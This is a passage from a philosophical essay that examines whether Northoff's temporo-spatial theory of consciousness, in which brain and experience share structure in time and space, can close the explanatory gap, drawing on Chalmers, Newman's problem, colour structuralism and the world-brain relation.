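| Infraslow cycle at 0.1 Hz | 10 seconds |
| Infraslow cycle at 0.01 Hz | 100 seconds |

A wave at 0.1 Hz completes 30 per cent of its cycle in three seconds, and a wave at 0.01 Hz completes only 3 per cent. If each experienced moment lasted a full cycle, it would last 10 to 100 seconds, but nobody reports hearing a minute and a half of music as a single present moment.

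Northoff and Huang could reasonably reply that slow activity belongs to the unnoticed background and shapes the stream of consciousness without anyone experiencing a slow cycle. James may seem to support this reply, since he distinguished the specious present from the events that pass through it. In a passage Arstila quotes, he compared the specious present to a rainbow on a waterfall, which stays in place while the water streams by.

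But James's rainbow stays the same while infraslow activity rises and falls, so the resemblance is weak. The stream of consciousness lasts for hours, but a series of short, overlapping moments would last just as long without an hour-long brain cycle. And if people do not experience the length of the slow cycles, brain and experience do not share that length. Slow activity would then be a cause or condition of experience, which may be true and important but is a different claim from saying that brain and experience have a common currency.

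Edmund Husserl's account of time doesn't support the shared duration either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology and Time-Consciousness* explains that Husserl wanted to describe lived time, which he thought the clock time of science presupposes. If lived time is not a series of moments that a clock can measure, then a 20-second brain cycle and a 20-second stretch of experience are not durations of the same kind. Northoff can draw on Husserl's descriptions of how present experience retains the past, but he can't also use clock time as the common measure without explaining how lived time relates to it.

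Fingelkurts, Fingelkurts and Neves (2010), in *Natural World Physical, Brain Operational, and Mind Phenomenal Space-Time*, are more sympathetic to a shared structure, but they too hold that people experience only the "now". They cite the view that people reconstruct anything beyond it in thought. On that view, a person can know that a concert has lasted an hour but never experiences the hour as a whole.

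### Experienced space

Northoff and Huang make the same claim about space. They write that a consciously perceived stimulus extends beyond its physical extent, and link this to the spread of the brain's response. Taken literally, the claim implies that a stimulus should look larger when the brain's response to it covers more cortex. In Li and colleagues' experiment, activity related to seeing the patch took about a tenth of a second to spread from the back of the brain to the front, but the patch presumably didn't appear to grow in that time.

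Within one visual area, the extent of activity does bear on apparent size, but the match is loose. Neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the view, so a larger picture normally activates a larger patch of that area. The centre of the view takes up much more cortex than the edges, yet a coin doesn't seem to shrink in proportion when someone looks slightly away from it. Expansion also mostly means spread into other areas, many of which have no such detailed map of the view. More generally, a representation need not match the size of what it represents, as Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate with the example of gigantic pictures of microscopic objects.

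Northoff and Huang could mean instead that the experience takes in more of the surroundings, so that the opera-goer sees the singer as part of a stage and a hall. That is more plausible, but then the experience has more contents rather than a larger content. Their theory already uses alignment to explain how experience includes the surroundings, so the spread of the response would add nothing to the explanation of experienced space.

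Dresp-Langley argues that there is nothing spatial to match, because consciousness is a state in time that has "no observable spatial dimensionality" and does not depend on a location in space. People remain conscious when they daydream with their eyes closed, without any spatial input from outside, so Dresp-Langley looks for the signature of consciousness in the timing of neural signals rather than in a region of activity.

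Fingelkurts and colleagues hold the opposite view, that experience has definite spatial as well as temporal properties. The disagreement is partly about what "experience" refers to. Someone looking at a mountain sees something large, with a left and a right side, but it makes little sense to ask how many centimetres wide their seeing is. Fingelkurts and colleagues are right if "experience" means the scene, while Dresp-Langley is right if it means the seeing. Neither view gives Northoff and Huang a reason to expect the scene to widen as activity spreads over the cortex.

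Space is therefore a harder case for the theory than time. Phillips can argue that experience shares the timing of its apparent objects because experiences themselves begin, last and end. He makes no such argument for space, and holds that experience, at least as it seems to the person having it, has no shape.

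## Whether shared structure closes the explanatory gap

Better experiments may yet show that brain activity and experience share the features Northoff describes, despite the mismatches between neural and experienced time. But that alone would not explain why experience accompanies brain activity. Northoff also needs an argument for how the shared structure would explain this.

### The argument in premises

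The parts of such an argument are scattered through Northoff's papers. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Brain activity has a certain structure in time and space.
2. Experience has the same structure.
3. When two things share their structure, their connection needs no further explanation.
4. The connection between brain activity and experience therefore needs no further explanation.

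Northoff states premises 1 and 2 openly. In *Non-Reductive Neurophilosophy*, Northoff (2022) proposes a "Spatiotemporal Phenomenology" that would use subjective time and space to describe the stream of consciousness, as well as qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and intentionality (the way experiences are about something).

Northoff does not state premise 3, so the reader has to supply it, but he comes close in several places. Northoff, Buccellato and Zilio write that brain and mind share their dynamics, "providing their connection". Northoff and Scalabrini think that the only way to connect brain and psyche is to describe the brain as psychoanalysts describe the psyche. According to the 2022 paper, shared time and space allow neural activity to "transform into phenomenal features". All three passages link brain and experience through what the two share, but none gives a reason why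 this link would leave nothing else to explain.

Northoff has not always tried to close the explanatory gap. In *Lessons From Astronomy and Biology for the Mind*, he limited himself to neuroscience and said he was not addressing the gap. Three years later, he and Zilio were much more ambitious and presented the theory as a bridge between neuronal and phenomenal features.

Premise 3 is false as it stands. Two clocks in different cities can tick at the same rate without being connected. Even when two things are connected, as a record and its music are, their shared rhythm explains only part of the connection. The groove explains why the record plays one tune rather than another, but not why there is any sound, since a record in its sleeve has the same groove and is silent. An explanation of the sound also has to include the needle and the loudspeaker.

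Northoff could repair the argument by claiming that an experience is identical to brain activity with the right structure. There would then be no connection left to explain, just as there is none between water and H₂O, because they are the same thing. Supporters of integrated information theory openly make a claim of this kind, so critics know which linking premise to dispute. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes an "explanatory identity" between the structure of an experience and a structure of causes and effects.

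An identity claim can also leave people unsatisfied. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, argue that theories that start from physics end in a "brute identity", an assertion that two things are the same with no explanation of why. In their view, finding more thorough correspondences won't help. They think integrated information theory avoids the problem because it starts from experience.

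Their criticism applies to Northoff, because his main brain measures come from signal analysis and he looked for their counterparts in experience afterwards. It may also apply to their own theory. Someone can grant that a causal structure is unified and specific, as an experience is, and still ask why it feels like anything. Hendren and colleagues answer that the identity becomes intuitive once people have seen it applied to space, time and objects. They may be right, but people can also get used to an identity without being able to explain it.

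### Structure and dynamics

Suppose someone has a toothache that throbs once a second, and a rhythm in their brain has exactly the same rate. The shared rhythm could explain why the pain throbs at that rate, but not why it hurts. This is Levine's gap again, and adding the pain's timing to an account of C-fibres or brain rhythms doesn't close it. Similarly, the length of a red flash doesn't explain why red looks as it does.

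The philosopher David Chalmers gave the objection a more general form. In 1995 he named the question of why brain processes come with experience the "hard problem". His best-known illustration is the zombie world. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes it as a world in which everything is physically the same as in ours but consciousness is absent. If such a world makes sense, the physical facts don't settle whether there is any experience. In 2003 Chalmers argued along these lines:

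1. Physical theories describe only structure (how things are arranged) and dynamics (how they change).
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Some facts about experience are not facts of that kind.
4. We therefore can't deduce all the facts about experience from a physical theory.

Most theories of consciousness face this objection, but the temporo-spatial theory is especially vulnerable to it because its supporters say that the brain's layout and dynamics are what matter for consciousness. Chalmers denies that these could ever be enough to explain it.

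A common reply is that zombies only seem possible because we don't yet understand how the brain works. People who knew no chemistry could imagine water without hydrogen, even though all water contains it. This is a reasonable defence of the view that experience is physical, but it attributes the gap to our lack of understanding without closing it. Defenders of any theory that equates experience with a brain process can give the same reply, so it doesn't support shared structure in particular.

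Northoff's more distinctive reply is to deny step 3. If experience consists of structure and dynamics, nothing prevents us from deducing facts about it from facts about the brain. This reply works for part of experience. A theory of this kind could explain why attention swings between inner and outer awareness at a certain rate, or why one thought lasts longer than another, and Chalmers can accept this. The reply has difficulty with the rest of experience, such as the hurting in the toothache.

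*An Unavoidable Mind-Set Reversal* argues that the methods of psychophysics and neuroscience remove qualities from the start, so the qualities can't reappear in the results. It lists the temporo-spatial theory among approaches that have correlated stimuli, brain states and conscious contents but haven't directly explained what consciousness is.

*Time is a river which sweeps consciousness along*, a comment on the 2020 hypothesis, traces objections to physicalism to an intuition that brain events can give rise to phenomena with properties unlike physical ones. The common currency weakens this intuition, because duration, at least, seems to belong to both brain events and experience. However, finding some shared properties doesn't remove the differences between them.

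### Earthquakes and stock markets

If shared structure were enough for experience, far too many things would be conscious. Northoff himself calls scale-free activity "ubiquitous in nature" and lists the climate, earthquakes, magnetic fields and stock markets as examples, yet nobody in this debate thinks that stock markets are conscious.

Northoff and Huang's appeal to the brain's own frequency range doesn't help here, since share prices, like brain activity, fluctuate over seconds, minutes and hours. A better defence is that consciousness requires all four mechanisms and not just a power law, but a stock market has loose counterparts of all four. Prices change from second to second within trends that last for months. Trading follows the rhythm of the working day. A brief piece of news can move prices for weeks, and how far they move depends on investors' mood beforehand. Some news affects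 only one company, while other news affects exchanges around the world.

Defenders could require the exact values that researchers measure in conscious brains, but they would have to explain why those values produce experience when slightly different ones don't. Or they could require that the structure occur in a brain. Many people would agree, but then something about brains besides their structure in time and space matters for consciousness, and the theory doesn't say what.

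Northoff treats the overlap with the rest of nature as an advantage. He says other theorists look for a special feature of the brain, whereas he looks at time and space, which are "non-special" and belong to the whole natural world. *From Speech Semantics to Brain Activity*, a study from the same research programme, likewise says that brain dynamics do not necessarily differ from those of other natural phenomena. This overlap makes it easier to see how the brain fits into nature, but harder to see why the brain is conscious when most of nature is not.

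The speech study also extends the "common currency" to the timescales that speech shares with a listener's brain activity, but leaves the link to conscious experience to future work. A microphone's signal also shares the timing of speech, probably more exactly than brain activity does, so sharing timescales with the world is not a sign of experience.

Northoff can avoid counting everything with scale-free structure as conscious by treating that structure as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, as he sometimes does. A stock market would then meet one condition for experience but not others. But he would have to give up premise 3, because the shared structure could leave the connection between brain activity and experience unexplained.

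### Newman's problem

Structure may be even easier to share than these examples suggest. In 1928 Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* explains how this problem affects claims about experience.

Suppose someone says only that certain things stand in some relation with a certain structure. In mathematics, a relation between two things at a time is just a set of ordered pairs. Let R be a relation among the members of a set D, and let C be any other collection with the same number of members. Match each member d of D with a different member f(d) of C, and define a new relation:

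R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}

C now has the same structure as D. For example, suppose only red and orange are similar among red, orange and blue. We can match red with a cup, orange with a key and blue with a shoe, and write down the pair "cup, key". The objects then have the same structure as the colours, because nothing required the list to stand for anything real. A claim that experience has a certain structure would therefore tell us only how many elements it has.

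Kleiner thinks this also threatens theories that assign structures to conscious systems. Integrated information theory, for example, provides a way to calculate a structure but no dictionary for translating it into experiences. Researchers can get around this with human subjects by using words such as "colour" to point to the experiences they mean, but not with animals that have no language.

Northoff is in a better position than most structuralists here because he specifies which relations he means, such as one event lasting longer than another or taking place within it. Putting a cup and a key on a list does not make one last longer than the other. The philosopher Holger Lyre offers a similar solution. According to Kleiner, Lyre follows Russell in holding that we can refer directly to some relations in time and space, which the sense organs carry over into the brain.

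This protection applies only when the relation is the same on both sides. In the meditation research, a difference between two neural timescales corresponds to a weak boundary between self and world. These are different kinds of relation, and the researchers choose how to match them. They have to find a correlation in their data, so they have less freedom than someone listing cups and keys. But the "complex" correspondences in Northoff's theory are still more open to Newman's objection than the simple ones.

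Kleiner's own solution is to require that the relation also have a counterpart in experience. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), which he wrote with Tim Ludwig, shows how this condition rules out arbitrary structures. The condition uses automorphisms, which are rearrangements of the elements that leave the structure unchanged. Suppose red and orange are similar and blue is equally far from both. Swapping red and orange then leaves every distance the same. If red and blue were the similar pair instead, the same swap would change the distances. The two structures can't both correspond to the same feature of experience, so researchers can't assign whichever one is convenient.

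Duration probably meets Kleiner's condition, since people can feel that one sound lasts longer than another. The power-law exponent is more doubtful. Northoff connects it with a sense of continuing through time, but he would have to show that this sense changes when the exponent of the person's experience changes. Showing this would make the claim of shared structure meaningful, but the claim would still not explain why anything with that structure has experiences.

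### Are experiences nothing but structure?

Premise 3 would be far more plausible if the qualities of experience were themselves structural, as some philosophers think they are. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, start from the fact that experiences resemble one another to different degrees. Red looks more like orange than like green, and parmesan smells more like vomit than like mint. Researchers can collect many such judgements and use them to arrange colours in a space where less similar colours are farther apart. Its dimensions are hue, saturation and lightness, and every shade has its own location.

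Fink and colleagues propose that an experience gets its character from its location in a space of similarities, rather than from some inner quality. On this view, red is whatever occupies red's place among the colours. They add that the brain mirrors this space, which gives them a test for neural correlates. Brain activity that merely accompanies colour experience may have any pattern, but the true correlate must preserve the similarities between colours, so activity for red should be more like activity for orange than like activity for green.

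*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) argues that a match is not enough and that the neural structure must also influence how people judge similarity. This is a sensible addition, because a brain region could happen to mirror the colour space without affecting how someone sorts colours.

An old objection is that two people could see colours differently while agreeing on how similar any two colours are. One might see red where the other sees green, with every other colour swapped to match. Whether this is possible depends on the shape of the colour space. If the colours formed a perfect circle, rotating it would preserve the distance between every pair of colours. The real space is irregular, so most swaps would change some similarities.

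Hendren and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kawakita and colleagues collected similarity judgements for 93 colours and looked for the best match between different people's colour spaces, without assuming that one person's red corresponded to another's. The structure appeared to hold across people with typical colour vision, which suggests that the relations between colours are rich enough to identify individual colours. However, Hendren and colleagues point out that matching relations are necessary for two people to have the same experience but don't prove that they do.

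Structuralism could therefore help to explain why an experience is one of red rather than green, but it doesn't explain why there is an experience at all. A computer file that lists the distances between 93 colours contains the whole structure, yet presumably the file has no experience. Fink and colleagues are sympathetic to the view that relations are all there is to an experience, but in this paper they defend structuralism mainly as a research method.

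Northoff can't simply adopt their view, because he has a different kind of structure in mind.

| | Similarity structure of colours | Temporal structure in Northoff's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What it relates | Kinds of experience, including ones the person is not having | Parts of a person's ongoing experience |
| What brain and experience must share | A pattern of similarities | A temporal feature, such as a duration |
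| How much it specifies | 4,278 distances for 93 colours | Often one number, such as an exponent |
| Whether it distinguishes red from green | Yes, if the space is irregular enough | Not by itself |

A structuralist about colour doesn't need the brain's response to red to last as long as the experience of red, so the mismatches between neural and experienced time are a problem for Northoff but not for Fink and colleagues. A red flash and a green flash can have the same temporal structure, as can the smell of coffee and the sound of a cello, so temporal structure alone can't explain how these experiences differ.

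To use the structuralist answer, Northoff would have to show that the timing of brain activity reflects the similarities between colours. Researchers could record people's brain responses to the 93 colours and try to predict the 4,278 judged distances between them from the timing of the responses alone. If timing predicted them as well as the pattern of active neurons did, Northoff could reasonably claim that temporal structure helps determine the qualities of experience. If it didn't, he would have to rely on the spatial layout of the activity, which the experience of a colour doesn't share.

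### From the mind-body problem to the world-brain problem

Northoff also tries to avoid the gap by changing the question. In 2020 he and his colleagues described the relation between neural and mental features as non-causal and as "intrinsic and transformative". "Intrinsic" suggests that the two belong together by nature, and "transformative" suggests that neural features turn into mental ones.

"Transformation" doesn't fit easily with "non-causal" and "intrinsic". A transformation normally takes time and has causes. Ice melts because something heats it, and the fact that ice and water consist of the same molecules does not explain the melting. If neural activity turns into experience in a similar way, some process should cause the change, and shared time and space would only be what stays the same throughout. If brain activity and experience are instead one thing under two descriptions,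 "non-causal" and "intrinsic" make sense, but nothing is transformed.

Northoff's fullest treatment is the book *The Spontaneous Brain* (2018). According to Penguin's description, he rejects the mind-body problem as an implausible way to approach mental features and offers no new solution to it. He wants philosophers to study the relation between world and brain instead. *Spatiotemporal neuroscience* (2020), the reply to comments on the common currency hypothesis, repeats that this relation should replace the mind-body problem.

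The book has attracted little discussion. *Book Review* (Dong and Zhang, 2021) explains that Northoff argues from models of the brain and of consciousness to an account of what exists. It finds three meanings in his "world-brain relation": the brain is part of the world, it repeats the world's structure on a smaller scale, and its activity continues the world's activity. Dong and Zhang think the approach deserves more attention, but call the replacement of the mind-body problem "a little too weird for most people".

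The three meanings are easier to separate than Northoff's use of the term suggests. He compares the brain to a small Russian doll inside a larger one, because both brain and world are scale-free. But a shared power-law exponent doesn't establish a relation between brain and world. Two sand piles on different continents can have the same exponent, though neither contains or affects the other. Experiments on alignment are better evidence of a relation, because they can show that brain activity changes when the timing of outside events changes.

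Northoff bases the world-brain relation on a form of ontic structural realism, the view that relations and structures are more basic than the things they relate. In his version, called "Spatiotemporal Ontology", the basic relations are temporal and spatial, with shorter scales nested in longer ones. On this view, mind and body would not be two kinds of thing that need connecting.

He argues from the brain data that an ontology of relations is more plausible than one of properties, because scale-free activity is a relation between frequencies. This is a weak argument. If one tree is twice as tall as another, that is a relation between their heights, but each tree still has its own height. Similarly, the power at each frequency could be a property of brain activity, and the exponent would describe how those properties compare.

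Even if relations are basic, the gap remains. Chalmers's argument is about what we can deduce from structure and dynamics, and a world made only of relations in time and space contains both. Northoff would still have to show how facts about experience follow from facts about those relations.

### The view from outside the brain

Northoff compares his change of question to the Copernican revolution. In *Lessons From Astronomy and Biology for the Mind*, he describes a visitor inside a city who can see the mosaic on the cathedral door but not how the cathedral fits into its surroundings. From a nearby mountain, the visitor can see the whole city. Northoff thinks neuroscientists should likewise look at the brain from outside, as part of the world.

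The example also shows what this viewpoint leaves out, since the visitor on the mountain can no longer see the mosaic. Studying how a brain fits into its environment may explain a great deal about why it developed its timescales, but what an experience is like seems to be a detail available only from inside. Copernicus's change of viewpoint also explained a specific fact, because the Earth's motion makes the planets sometimes appear to travel backwards across the sky. Northoff would need an equally specific fact about experience that follows from thinking of the brain as part of the world.

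Northoff's best candidate is the point of view, the fact that each person experiences the world from somewhere within it. In *Non-Reductive Neurophilosophy*, he suggests that scale-free activity anchors the brain in the world and so provides the basis for a point of view. He calls this anchoring "pre-phenomenal" because people don't experience it as such. But a weather station also has a location in the world and responds to what happens around it, so the theory still has to explain how this anchoring becomes a point of view that someone experiences.

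In 2024 Northoff and a co-author applied this account to artificial intelligence. They concluded that current systems such as ChatGPT have no point of view and therefore no basic subjectivity, consciousness or self, although they do not rule these out for future systems. Their conclusion depends on the premise that a point of view requires timescales shared with the world. They support this premise with studies that relate people's brain timescales to measures of the self. Such studies can't show that subjectivity is impossible without those timescales, just as a study of birds can't show that flight is impossible without feathers. Their evidence that AI lacks the right timescales is also weak. They point out that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, could not play chess, but general-purpose models now perform many kinds of task, and a narrow range of skills is little evidence about timescales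 anyway. If stock markets can be scale-free, engineers could presumably build a machine that is too. On Northoff's account, this would not make the machine conscious, because he regards the relation to the world as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

### Where the gap goes

Because the world-brain relation is only a necessary condition, some brains can have it without having experiences. A person in dreamless sleep is still part of the world, and sounds can still alter the timescales of the sleeping brain. In Liu and colleagues' study, sedated volunteers kept their scale-free networks. The explanatory gap therefore reappears as the question of why some world-brain relations come with experience and others don't.

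Northoff might object that this question brings back the separate mind he wants to get rid of. That would be a good answer to Descartes, who thought mind and body were different substances, but not to Levine, who asked his question about pain without assuming a separate mind. Anyone can ask the same question about a process that includes the brain's surroundings.

Some questions do disappear when people stop asking them in the old terms. Biologists, for example, stopped looking for a vital force that makes matter alive because they could explain growth, reproduction and the other things the force was supposed to account for. Northoff has no comparable explanation of why pain hurts or why red looks as it does. Closer to Truth lists as an open question whether structure in time and space can by itself explain why experience feels the way it does.

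One advantage of the new question is that researchers can work on part of it. They can compare the brain's relation to the world in dreaming and dreamless sleep, or before seen and unseen stimuli, and find out which relations accompany experience. This would improve the list of neural correlates and might extend it beyond the brain, but it would not explain why those relations accompany experience and others don't.

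In the 2020 reply, Northoff and his colleagues compare a mental feature to a small Russian doll inside the longer timescales of the brain, which are inside the still longer timescales of body and world. This nesting could explain the smallest doll's size and its place among the others. But all the dolls consist of the same relations in time and space, so the nesting does not explain why the smallest involves experience and the largest, as far as anyone knows, does not.
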